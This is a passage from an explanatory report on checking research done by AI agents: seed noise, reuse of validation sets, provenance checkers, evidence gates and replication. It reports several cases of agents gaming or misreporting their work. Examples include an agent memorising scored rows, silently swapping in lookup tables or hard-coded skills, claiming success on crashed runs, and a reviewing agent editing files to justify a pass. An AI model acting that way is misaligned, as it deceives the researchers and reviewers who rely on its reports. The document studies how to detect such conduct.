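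The team must also decide in advance how many fresh runs to do. If it keeps adding seeds until the method passes, or lets the agent submit one candidate after another for confirmation, it is selecting lucky results again.

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built these steps into a system that develops software for steering spacecraft. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 adjusts the settings of a training script. Before each run, it must write down a hypothesis and a numerical result that would count as failure. One log records every completed experiment, and another records every proposal, including invalid ones and failures.

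When the search ends, the system measures seed noise on a fixed baseline and reruns the best configuration with fresh seeds. It accepts the result only if the gain exceeds the noise by a set margin. It then removes the agent's changes one at a time to see which contributed. Jain and Linares also ran a random search over the same settings. On a docking task, the random search never found a usable controller, while the agent's controller avoided the forbidden zone with every seed. The gains on both tasks were many times the seed noise, so they were an easy test of the procedure. A gain of 0.004 with a noise level of 0.003 would be much harder to judge.

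Compute time is the main obstacle. In autoresearch, 18 confirmation runs of five minutes would take an hour and a half. In the Hugging Face project, 18 runs would take about 5,500 processor-hours, half the agent's budget. A team that has enough compute for only three runs on each side can still confirm large gains. With $s = 0.003$, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.007, and it should describe anything much smaller as unconfirmed.

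### Using the same validation set many times

Re-running an experiment with new seeds doesn't remove luck that comes from the validation examples. For example, if an agent has found settings that happen to suit one set of validation photographs, new runs with those settings will tend to do well on the same photographs.

In theory, each score reveals something about the validation set. A score is a fair estimate of performance on new data when the model was chosen without using the validation examples. Once an agent uses the scores to decide what to try next, its later models depend on those examples, and their scores may no longer be fair estimates. In an extreme case, an agent that submits predictions could change one answer at a time, check whether the accuracy rises, and work out all the labels without learning anything about land use.

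Small validation sets can give scores that are much too high. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the loops reused one set of questions to choose between instructions, and true accuracy was measured on 600 other questions. The final scores on the reused set were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when it had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reported a more reassuring result with much larger validation sets, most of which had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Claude Opus agents worked on eight tasks, including classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language model. The agents could get validation scores but not see the examples, and some searches ran for several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, the validation score stayed close to the score on held-out data that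 the agents never used.

Bertran and colleagues explain this by description length. A successful training method is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a batch size. A short list has little room for information about individual validation examples. They use a standard result to make this precise. Suppose a search could end in any of $M$ models, and the list of possibilities does not depend on the validation set. With $n$ validation examples and a metric between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that all $M$ models satisfy:

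$$|\text{validation score} - \text{true score}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The number of possible models appears inside a logarithm, so it can grow enormously without making the guarantee much weaker.

They tested the explanation in two ways. In the first test, one model compressed the agent's method into a note of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from that note and the training data, without the original code or any validation scores. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. When the note was blank, fresh agents scored only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the notes contained the useful information.

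In the second test, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, this single bit of feedback worked at least as well as full scores. It also limits $M$. With 50 attempts, about 14 million sequences of answers can end at the seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation examples, the formula guarantees that the score is within 2.4 points of its true value at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. A sharper version of the formula gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points in the classification experiments.

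The guarantee for the short notes is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token note guarantees accuracy only to within about 20 points, so the case for the first test rests more on its experimental results than on the mathematics. Bertran and colleagues mention another possible explanation for those results. Earlier work suggests that models in a typical search make similar predictions, which would also limit overfitting.

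Whether overfitting counts as "little" also depends on the size of the claimed improvement. The classification tasks with one-bit feedback had gaps of up to 1.9 percentage points between validation and held-out accuracy, larger than many published improvements. In the earlier example, the 5% criterion for reproducing a result would be about 0.05 bits per byte, 12 times the claimed gain. The experiments are good evidence that reusing a large validation set rarely creates a large false improvement, but they can't rule out a small one.

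Small differences can still matter when agents compete. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine learning competitions. When researchers chose each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score, the share of submissions that won medals rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that increase was probably luck, since choosing by test score favors submissions that happened to do well on the test set. *AIRA_2* also attributes the gap to agents that game the scores they report, so reuse of the validation set is not the only cause.

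The reassuring results depend on keeping the validation examples away from the agent. When Bertran and colleagues let agents see the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score above all else, the agents trained on it. On some tasks, the team also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels to encourage overfitting. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents working from 128-token notes failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it.

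Some agents exploit visible examples without encouragement. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) put two leading agents in the same unsupervised loop, working on recordings of Quran recitation. One used only general methods, even when this lowered its score, while the other memorized the rows it was scored on. Each agent behaved consistently across its runs, so ranking them by final score alone would have put the memorizing agent first.

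## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

A provenance record links a reported number to the run that produced it. Anyone trying to reproduce the result needs that link, because the report gives only a number, while an overnight search can leave a hundred logs with several accuracies in each.

### What the record contains

Suppose the land-use agent reports a test accuracy of 79.4% for its new training schedule. A complete record would have these parts:

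| Part | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 417 | Confusing this run with a similar one |
| Code version | The Git commit that the run used | Checking code that the agent edited later |
| Data version | A fingerprint of the test photographs and labels | Comparing scores from different test sets |
| Configuration | Seed 12, learning rate 0.001 | Repeating the run with different settings |
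| Raw output | A results file in which `test_accuracy` is 0.79431 | Relying on the agent's own account |
| Link to the paper | Table 1, "new schedule" row, from `test_accuracy` in run 417 | Giving a real number the wrong label |

Experiment trackers connect a metric to a run, and version control records changes to files, but neither normally records which sentence in the paper relies on which value. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim its own record, containing the evidence file, the exact field and value, and the result of any check.

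In the paper's example, an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the log shows a smaller gain. A program extracts the claim, looks up the value linked to it and marks the claim "unsupported." A reviewer can then find the claim without reading everything the agent did. If someone corrects the claim later, the old version and the failed check stay in the record. The paper describes a design for such a system but doesn't test one.

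Some reported numbers come from more than one run. A gain of 1.3 points, for example, is the difference between two runs' scores, so its record should include both runs and the formula. As with the log of runs, the system that launches the jobs should fill in this record, because if the agent filled it in, it could repeat a mistake from its paper.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number goes through several steps between the run and the paper. For example, the scorer prints 0.79431, a script saves it, and the agent rounds it to 79.4%, copies it into a table and repeats it in the abstract. At any step, the agent can pick up a neighboring value instead, such as the validation accuracy.

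*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) traced a mistake of this kind in a paper by the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. That paper reported a score of 25.39 on the task of distributing language models efficiently across processors. The score came from one of the system's ablations, and the code it presented as its solution scored only 22.79. The mistake made the improvement over the published human result of 21.89 look almost four times as large as it was.

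The system had given summaries of every stage of the search, including the ablations, to the model that wrote the paper. Three other papers had the same problem. In one, the reported score was worse than the solution's real score, which a deliberate search for flattering numbers would not explain.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) measured how common such mistakes are by re-analyzing all 540 judgments released with the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, four for each of its 135 submissions. The judge recorded a failure on 52% of the checks on whether a paper matched its code and 38% of those on whether numbers traced to recorded outputs, but on only 1% of the checks for typed-in values. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. These rates depend partly on the judge, since a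 second judge was more lenient.

Members of the team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, without seeing their automatic checker's verdicts. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction mistakes. Of the other 211, 158 came from the source the paper described, 47 matched only a value from the wrong source, and 6 matched nothing in the available files. The wrong-source numbers made up 89% of the 53 unsupported ones, or 81% after a correction for how the team chose its sample.

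| Mistake | What the paper reported | Where the number appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 | The standard deviation of a different run |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's result |
| Wrong average | A mean over three seeds | The result for one seed |
| Unrelated number | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

The figure of about four in five is weaker evidence against fabrication than it looks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also deliberately altered numbers and searched the agents' files for them. They found matches for 88%, so an invented number would usually have a match too.

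The kind of match is more informative. A reported fidelity of 0.9992 that matches the baseline's final fidelity is probably a mix-up, but an agent could have invented the multiplier of 1.57 and matched the timing by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few matches as unrelated, so misattribution seems to be the main problem in this sample. Of the six numbers that matched nothing, some came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing and not saved them, so the six are not clear fabrications either.

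### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares both the digits and the words around each number, because a search for the digits alone would miss misattributed numbers. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it always gives the same result for the same files.

The checker reads the paper's source and extracts numbers that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It skips plain whole numbers because most are counts or years. It then searches files written by programs, such as logs and result tables, and ignores the agent's code and notes. It also skips long lists of raw data, where chance matches are common. A value is a candidate source if it rounds to the reported number, so 0.79431 is a candidate for 79.4%.

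Next, it scores how well each candidate's context fits the paper:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of meaningful words near the number in the paper. For a number in a table, these come from the row label, column header and caption. $E$ is the set of words in the candidate's field name, log line and file path. Suppose $C$ has eight words, $E$ has four, and they share three. Together they contain nine different words, so the score is $3/(\sqrt{9}\sqrt{8})$, or about 0.35. If they shared only one word, the score would be about 0.11, which is below the checker's minimum of 0.12.

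The last step tests whether a wrong number would have done equally well. For a reported value of 0.4583, the checker makes up ten decoys between 0.4573 and 0.4593 and scores each as if the paper had reported it. It then calculates:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of decoys}}$$

The checker certifies the number only if $p$ is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the real number has to beat all of them, which gives $p = 1/11$. A single tie raises $p$ to 2/11, so the checker does not certify it.

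In one paper, an agent reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best candidate was the field `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified it. In another paper, the reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best of these was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker rejected it. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

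| Method | Correctly sourced numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| The checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the checker's best candidates | About 150 | 19 |

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. The team had fixed the checker's rules before labelling any numbers, and its accuracy was about the same (27 of 29) on submissions not used during development. By contrast, searching for the reported value accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the development sample and 87% in the later one.

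The word score accounted for most rejections of misattributed numbers. Adding the decoy test did not make certification more accurate on the labelled numbers, but it cut the share of deliberately altered numbers that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%. This reduction would matter more with an agent that invented results.

Claude Opus 5.5 recognized many more of the sound numbers but also accepted more than a third of the unsupported ones. Of the numbers the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct. Using both therefore gives stronger evidence than using either alone.

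### What an unverified number means

The checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper, but most of the rest are also correctly sourced. Of the 126 numbers it left uncertified in the labelled sample, 80 came from the right source and 46 were unsupported, so a team that rejected every uncertified number would discard more correctly sourced numbers than unsupported ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 sound numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker found the right entry but the word score was slightly too low, often because the sentence contained several numbers. For 6, the file held so many similar results that decoys scored as well as the right entry. For the other 18, a different entry scored best. None of these problems is evidence against the number, so a person should check an uncertified number before anyone calls it wrong.

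The checker is also an uncertain guide to which agents keep the best records. Across 99 submissions, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable. They may be, but part of the gap must come from the checker. It finds only about a third of traceable numbers overall, so it could not have certified 76% of Astra's unless they were unusually easy to match. Clear field names in the result files would make them easier to match.

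The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had examined only a few headline results in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reported those correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they would need more labelled examples to confirm it.

### Requiring evidence before the claim

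A research system can also refuse to publish a result until the agent supplies evidence for it. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) does this with two gates. Before a task starts, the agent submits a contract that names the run, its metrics, the files it must produce and the status it must reach. The approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD." After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program that records experiments, to confirm that the run exists, has finished and has produced the files.

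Chen tested EviBound on eight small tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the agent had only prompts telling it to reflect on and criticize its work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, but none passed verification. With both gates, seven passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds because, without the gates, the agent did not have to log anything. A missing record therefore does not show that the agent hadn't done the work. Chen also designed all the tasks and ran each one once. Chen argues that one run is enough because a record either exists or it doesn't, but whether an agent creates a record can vary between runs.

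The case for having both gates is weaker still. Chen reports a 25% hallucination rate with the verification gate alone, or two tasks out of eight. But according to the case studies, the verification gate rejected the claims from both tasks. The approval gate would have saved the time spent on the runs, but it wasn't needed to keep the claims out of the report.

EviBound also does not compare the reported number with the recorded one. If the contract includes a metric, the verification gate checks only that the logged value falls within an allowed range. One of Chen's own examples of a false claim is a report of 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file contains 76.2%. That report would pass if the contract allowed any accuracy above 70%. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that checking whether files exist will approve reports that contradict their own logs.

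*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) announced an experimental Google prototype in July 2026, which the technical paper calls ScientistOne. Its writing model links every sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log, and a program checks that the two numbers agree. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed. Most of the 12 failures were extraction mistakes, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result.

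The program accepts differences of up to 5%, which is too loose for many results. In the land-use example, it would accept the baseline's 78.1% as evidence for the new schedule's 79.4%. ScientistOne does separately check that the main score matches the best run.

A stricter method is to recompute each number. *PaperAnchor* (2026) gives every number a recipe, a short program that calculates it from the raw results, and reruns the recipes whenever the writing agent edits the paper. If a number no longer follows from the data, the agent gets the correct value. In tests, this feedback removed all the planted errors. A recipe can also check a number that appears in no log, such as the 1.3-point gain. Someone still needs to confirm that each recipe uses the right runs, since one that subtracts the wrong baseline will give the same wrong answer on every rerun.

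### Google's audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also built the CoE (Chain-of-Evidence) Audit to check finished papers. They ran five research systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, three times on each of the same five problems in computer systems, which produced 75 papers.

One check re-runs the submitted code with a trusted scorer and compares the result with the score reported in the paper. It allows a difference of 1% or three standard deviations, whichever is larger. The team left one problem out of this check because its scores depended on the computer's speed. The other checks look for code that breaks the task's rules, references that don't exist, and method descriptions that don't match the code.

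| System | Scores reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Nonexistent references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
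| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

A re-run may fail to reproduce a score that was reported honestly. Some of AutoResearchClaw's submissions failed because they lacked helper files, and others because the system had used a slightly different scorer. Provenance records would help separate these cases from false reports by identifying the files and scorer that the original run used.

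Google evaluated its own system, so the comparison needs caution. It designed ScientistOne to meet the standard that the audit measures, and it adapted the competing systems to the tasks. The AI Scientist needed changes to 14 parts of its prompts before it produced valid solutions. Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations to this poor fit with the tasks, and they advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule violations or on whether methods matched the code. People confirmed the reported failures in the first three checks, but nobody measured how many failures the audit missed.

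The announcement also appears to misattribute an example. Meng and Pfister say that the competing systems described simple code in grand terms, and they cite "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers". In the technical paper, that description comes from the one ScientistOne paper whose method did not match its code.

### Testing gates on frozen workspaces

*VeriLoop* applies stricter rules to numbers than EviBound does. Its automatic gates flag a number with the wrong sign, a number missing from the cited log file, and a mean and error range that don't appear together on one line. They also scan the code for problems such as results typed directly into it. Yang and colleagues tested the gates on 16 frozen workspaces, each containing an agent's code, logs and report. Nine were sound and seven had defects.

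The gates blocked five of the seven defective workspaces, but they blocked one of them for the wrong reason. That workspace's report gave a total of 720.591 when the monthly figures added up to 720.587. After Yang and colleagues corrected the total, the gates still blocked the workspace because they couldn't match 28 other figures that the agent had converted to different units.

The team planted five of the seven defects, and the other two were the agents' own mistakes. The gates caught four of the planted defects for the right reason and neither of the agents' mistakes. The sample is very small, but it suggests that testing with planted errors can overstate how well a checker would work in use.

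The gates also blocked two of the nine sound workspaces. In one, the report calculated a confidence interval from logged counts and explained how, but the interval itself was not in the log. In the other, the report correctly described a logged value of −1.4598 as "1.4598 percentage points below," which the gates treated as a sign error.

Yang and colleagues finalized the rules while looking at these workspaces, so they also ran the gates on new ones. The gates wrongly flagged two of the 289 numbers in 18 reports. None of those reports had a defect, so the test could not measure how many errors the gates would miss. The team recommends blocking a report when the code scan finds a problem, but sending warnings about numbers to a reviewer.

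### Accurate records of unsound runs

A perfect trace shows where a number came from, but the run itself may still be faulty. The wrongly calculated RMSEs in *VeriLoop*, for example, matched the log exactly.

The same can happen with a score that passes a re-run. One task in Google's audit was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. DeepScientist's code scored 0.697, and a re-run confirmed the score. But the code had moved values into the wrong columns, and the scorer did not check for this. One ScientistOne paper used the same trick. Both papers passed the audit because most of its five AI judges missed the problem.

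Conclusions can also go beyond the numbers that support them. In *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five papers that AI systems had written from finished results. They found one wrong number among the 618 they checked, but five claims that went further than the evidence. In one paper, every number was correct, but the abstract stated that "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers" when the study had tested only one, logistic regression.

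## Checking that the code tests what the paper claims

Suppose the land-use agent plans to compare its new training schedule with the old one on 20,000 photographs. The computer runs out of memory, so the agent edits the script to load only the first 2,000. The new schedule scores 1.3 points higher, and the agent reports that the new schedule improves accuracy without mentioning that it loaded only 2,000 photographs.

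This result would pass a locked scorer, which measures both models correctly, and a re-run, which loads the same 2,000 photographs. The gain would appear again with new seeds, and the provenance record would lead to the right runs. But the report's claim is about the full dataset, and the schedule may not help with that much data. Nobody has tested whether it does.

An agent can also replace the model. If it can't get a question-answering model to run, it might write a table of stored answers instead, which the scorer would mark correct. Someone would have to read the code or try new questions to find out that there was no model.

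### Substitutions that look like experiments

Silent substitutions can be hard to spot because most of the experiment is real. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues gave coding agents an hour to reproduce a figure from a published paper. One figure tested whether a game-playing agent could use skills it had learned while exploring to solve new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the skills directly into the code, including some that solved the test tasks, so its experiment involved no learning. Another figure tested whether a model of atomic forces still worked at high temperatures after training at low ones. GPT-5.5 generated both the low- and high-temperature data with a function that had no temperature setting. The researchers picked these cases from the runs that did worst compared with their own agent, so they don't show how common such substitutions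 are.

The substitution can also be in the data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent combining data from several published trials. It couldn't read one trial's results because they were in an image, so it estimated the missing averages from assumed starting values. It then applied a standard statistical method and reported an effect with a p-value of 0.047. Someone who compared the code with the stated method would find no fault in the statistics. This case is borderline because the agent called the step a reconstruction, but its main conclusion still depended on numbers that nobody had measured.

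Some changes are unavoidable when time or memory is short. Falck and colleagues let agents run a smaller version of an experiment if the agents describe the reduction. In the land-use example, an agent that reported a gain "with 2,000 training photographs" would be making a narrower but true claim.

### Writing the requirements down first

To spot a substitution, a checker needs to know what the experiment was supposed to contain. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built ABE-Ralph, a system that starts from a written contract listing the paper's claims, the parts the method must have, the data, baselines, metrics and computing budget. An agent then finds the data, builds the method, tries it on 5 to 10 examples, runs the full experiment and writes a report.

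One contract covers a method for finding text passages that answer a question. It specifies two question sets, with an older keyword-search method as the baseline. The new method should find a correct passage among its top 20 results for about 78% of questions, though 73% to 80% is acceptable. The replication fails if keyword search does as well or better. The agent has up to 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor.

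The contract also limits how an agent may respond to a crash. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model runs out of memory while training on images of 256 by 256 pixels. An unrestricted agent might shrink the images to 64 by 64, which would remove fifteen-sixteenths of the pixels and change the experiment. ABE-Ralph is supposed to keep the image size and process fewer images at a time, adding up the results of several small batches before each update to the model. This usually comes close to the original training, although some models have layers that behave differently with small batches.

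A contract constrains only the choices it specifies. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) argues that if a plan leaves out the data split, the baseline or the rule for choosing seeds, an agent can choose it after seeing the data. The passage-finding contract sets no minimum amount of training data, so it would not rule out the land-use agent's shortcut. GPT-4.1 wrote that contract, and a person should check model-written contracts before anyone relies on them.

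### ABE-Ralph's three checks

After the experiment, ABE-Ralph applies a numerical check, a semantic check and a structural check. The numerical check compares the new results with the published ones:

$$V_{\text{quant}} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \operatorname{sign}(m_t - m_b) = \operatorname{sign}(m_t^* - m_b^*) \;\text{ and }\; \frac{|m_t - m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|} \le \epsilon$$

Here $m_t$ is the new method's score, $m_b$ is the baseline's, and the asterisks mark the published values. The new method must beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score must be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the published score. If either condition fails, $V_{\text{quant}}$ is 0.

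The land-use shortcut could easily pass this check. Suppose the published scores are 79.4% for the new schedule and 78.1% for the old one, and training on a tenth of the photographs gives 76.0% and 75.5%. The new schedule still scores higher, and its 76.0% differs from the published 79.4% by less than the 5% tolerance in the passage-finding contract.

For the semantic check, a language model compares the contract with the results and logs, and gives a verdict $V_{\text{qual}}$ of 0 or 1. It is meant to catch shortcuts such as typed-in values. The structural check compares the agent's code with a reference implementation:

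$$V_{\text{struct}} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \operatorname{Sim}(G_{\text{impl}}, G_{\text{ref}}) \ge \tau \;\text{ and the code contains every required part}$$

$G_{\text{impl}}$ and $G_{\text{ref}}$ are call graphs, which are maps of which functions in a program call which others. $\operatorname{Sim}$ measures how alike the two maps are, and $\tau$ is the minimum similarity. The final verdict multiplies the three results, so one failure is enough to reject the experiment:

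$$V = V_{\text{quant}} \times V_{\text{qual}} \times V_{\text{struct}}$$

The step-by-step algorithms in the paper's appendix are much weaker than these formulas. There, the numerical check only confirms that the results file has entries for the right datasets and method, and the final decision doesn't use its result. The semantic check gives Claude the paper's claims and the agent's report, but not the code or logs. The structural check searches one file for the required parts, but the passage-finding contract doesn't list any. The verdict on that experiment would therefore rest almost entirely on Claude's reading of the agent's own report, and a report that left out the substitution could pass.

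### Failures in 30 runs

Yu and colleagues used ABE-Ralph to reproduce 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning. Thirteen runs passed every check, and the other 17 had at least one of five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished experiment | 16 | The agent completed 4 of 12 planned conditions for an image generator. |
| Unreported change to the procedure | 6 | All nine runs on continuous-control tasks crashed, but the report claimed success on them from a simpler task. |
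| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | The agent tested a language model on tasks of its own choice instead of the paper's. |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | An image model that needs extensive pretraining lost to an older design when trained on a small dataset. |
| Correct value under the wrong name | 2 | The results file used "acc" instead of "accuracy". |

Because of the reversals, cutting the data is worse than adding a little noise. A method's advantage may appear only with a large dataset, so a small experiment can give a precise result that favors the wrong method.

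Yu and colleagues report a "robust execution rate" of 93%, meaning that about 28 of the 30 runs executed. This rate does not measure the share of faults that ABE-Ralph detected. Only 13 runs were clean, so at least 15 of those that executed had some failure.

The paper doesn't report how often ABE-Ralph's checks miss faults or raise false alarms. A run counts as clean if it passes the checks, so missed faults make the clean group look larger. To measure missed faults, the team would have to plant known substitutions or have people inspect the clean runs without seeing the verdicts. Some of the flagged faults may be false alarms. A correct value under the wrong name is a formatting error, and one of the five "missing method" cases was a model whose training became unstable, which can happen in an honest attempt.

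Some of the cases are also uncertain. According to the main text, an agent replaced a text generator with a lookup table that matched the expected scores. The appendix describes a different fault in the same experiment, in which the generator answered from memory when its document search failed and got 1.8% of answers right instead of 42.1%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the semantic check is the most important, because removing it lowered the average quality score of 44.2 by 5.5 points, while removing the structural check lowered it by 1.6 and removing the numerical check by 0.7. But they removed the checks by deleting instructions from the agent's prompts. The 5.5-point drop suggests that the semantic check's instructions helped the agent do better work, but it is weak evidence of which check catches the most substitutions.

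### Comparing code with a reference implementation

A more basic weakness of structural comparison is that similar structure doesn't imply correct behavior, or vice versa. One programmer might write out each step of a model's attention mechanism (the part that decides which words or image patches to combine), while another calls a single library function. The call graphs would differ greatly even if both programs gave the same outputs. A strict similarity threshold would reject correct code, but loosening it would let more faulty code through.

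Faulty code can also look almost identical to the reference. Loading 2,000 photographs instead of 20,000 changes one number and leaves the call graph unchanged, as does using the wrong denominator in the error calculation that *VeriLoop* describes. Searching the code for required components is an even weaker check, because a script can define a component and never use it, or use it and multiply its output by zero.

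Testing what the code does when it runs avoids some of these problems. If a trusted implementation exists, a checker can load the same weights into both programs, feed them the same inputs and compare the outputs, which should agree apart from rounding. The system that launches the run can count how many different training examples the script uses and how often it updates the model. To detect a lookup table, a checker can scramble the model's weights and score it again. The accuracy should collapse, but it won't change if the answers come from a table.

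A language model can also read the paper and the code together to look for mismatches. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, tests how well models do this. The best models were usually right when they reported a mismatch, but they missed too many. Reported mismatches are therefore worth investigating, but finding none isn't strong evidence that the code matches the paper. *Dude* (2026) divides the search into one pass that starts from the paper and one that starts from the code. The second pass seems better suited to finding silent substitutions, because the paper doesn't mention them.

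### Running the experiment as part of the review

Some substitutions show up only when someone follows the written method and gets a different number. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a tool built on Claude Code that does this for mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by finding the internal parts responsible. It checks whether the plan, code and conclusions agree, repeats the experiment without access to the report, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

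One AI-written study reported a correlation of 0.66 for its explanation of how a model completes acronyms. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and flagged the mismatch, which Bai and colleagues traced to a line of the study's code that used only the first 20 examples. The report hadn't mentioned this restriction, and the human reviewer missed it. The restriction made the result look slightly worse, so a reviewer looking only for suspiciously good numbers would not have found it. In another study, the research agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis even though the parts it had identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

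Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found, and reported 51 others. Its judgments agreed with the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. Versions that couldn't run the code, or could read only the report, agreed about 45% of the time and failed projects too readily.

The 51 extra failures are harder to interpret. Some were real, like the mismatch in the acronym study, but others came from different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. MechEvalAgent also marked an item as failed if any of three runs failed it, which catches more faults but raises more false alarms. If none of the extra failures were real, only 57% of the failures it reported would be correct. The reviewers rated its work above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's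 authors, and only one reviewed each project.

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, mentions agents that claimed to have run ablations missing from their code. Agents that check research can also make substitutions. Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although they were told not to. Bai and colleagues restricted the agent's access to the files and monitored them for changes, but it still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy and run unchanged.

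### Training an agent to replicate papers

Replication can also reveal a substitution without anyone comparing code. AutoExperiment and EXP-Bench give the agent part of the original code, but Replica, a set of 310 tasks that Falck and colleagues built from 100 papers, gives it only the paper with one figure removed. The agent has one hour to produce the missing figure, using a seventh of an Nvidia H200 processor. It must not download the original paper, use code written for it, or work out the data from other parts of the text.

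Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that plans experiments and has GPT-5.5 write the code. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a grading guide for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then spent ten minutes inspecting the code, the working record and the original figure. It graded how closely the agent's figure matched the original, how well that figure supported the paper's claim, how faithful the method was, and the agent's effort and integrity.

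According to this judge, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the 68 tasks from scientific papers it had not trained on. But training had rewarded Faraday for scoring well with this same judge, so the comparison depends on the judge's accuracy.

To test the judge, Falck and colleagues had experts rank several attempts at the same figure. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

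$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, meaning they ordered about 60% of pairs the same way. Agreement between two experts was 0.30 (65% of pairs), and agreement between two runs of the judge was 0.66 (83%). The judge was therefore much more consistent than the experts but only a rough guide to their opinions. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, because the team chose tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed.

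In a second study, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both competitors' in 29 of 41 rankings, when chance would give about 14. This is good evidence for the cases tested, but it doesn't establish that experts prefer Faraday overall, because the team included only attempts that the judge had already rated well above the others.

A replicator used as a check must also be able to report that a claim is false. The papers in Replica are mostly well-known ones whose results probably hold, and Falck and colleagues say that a larger collection would need judges that recognize results that don't replicate. They created ten tasks by changing a paper's claim, usually to its opposite. In one, they replaced the finding that a correction step in the Adam training method matters with the claim that it is unnecessary. These tasks could measure how often an agent notices a false claim, but the team used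 them to study innovation and reported only which agent the judge scored higher.

### Rules against copied results

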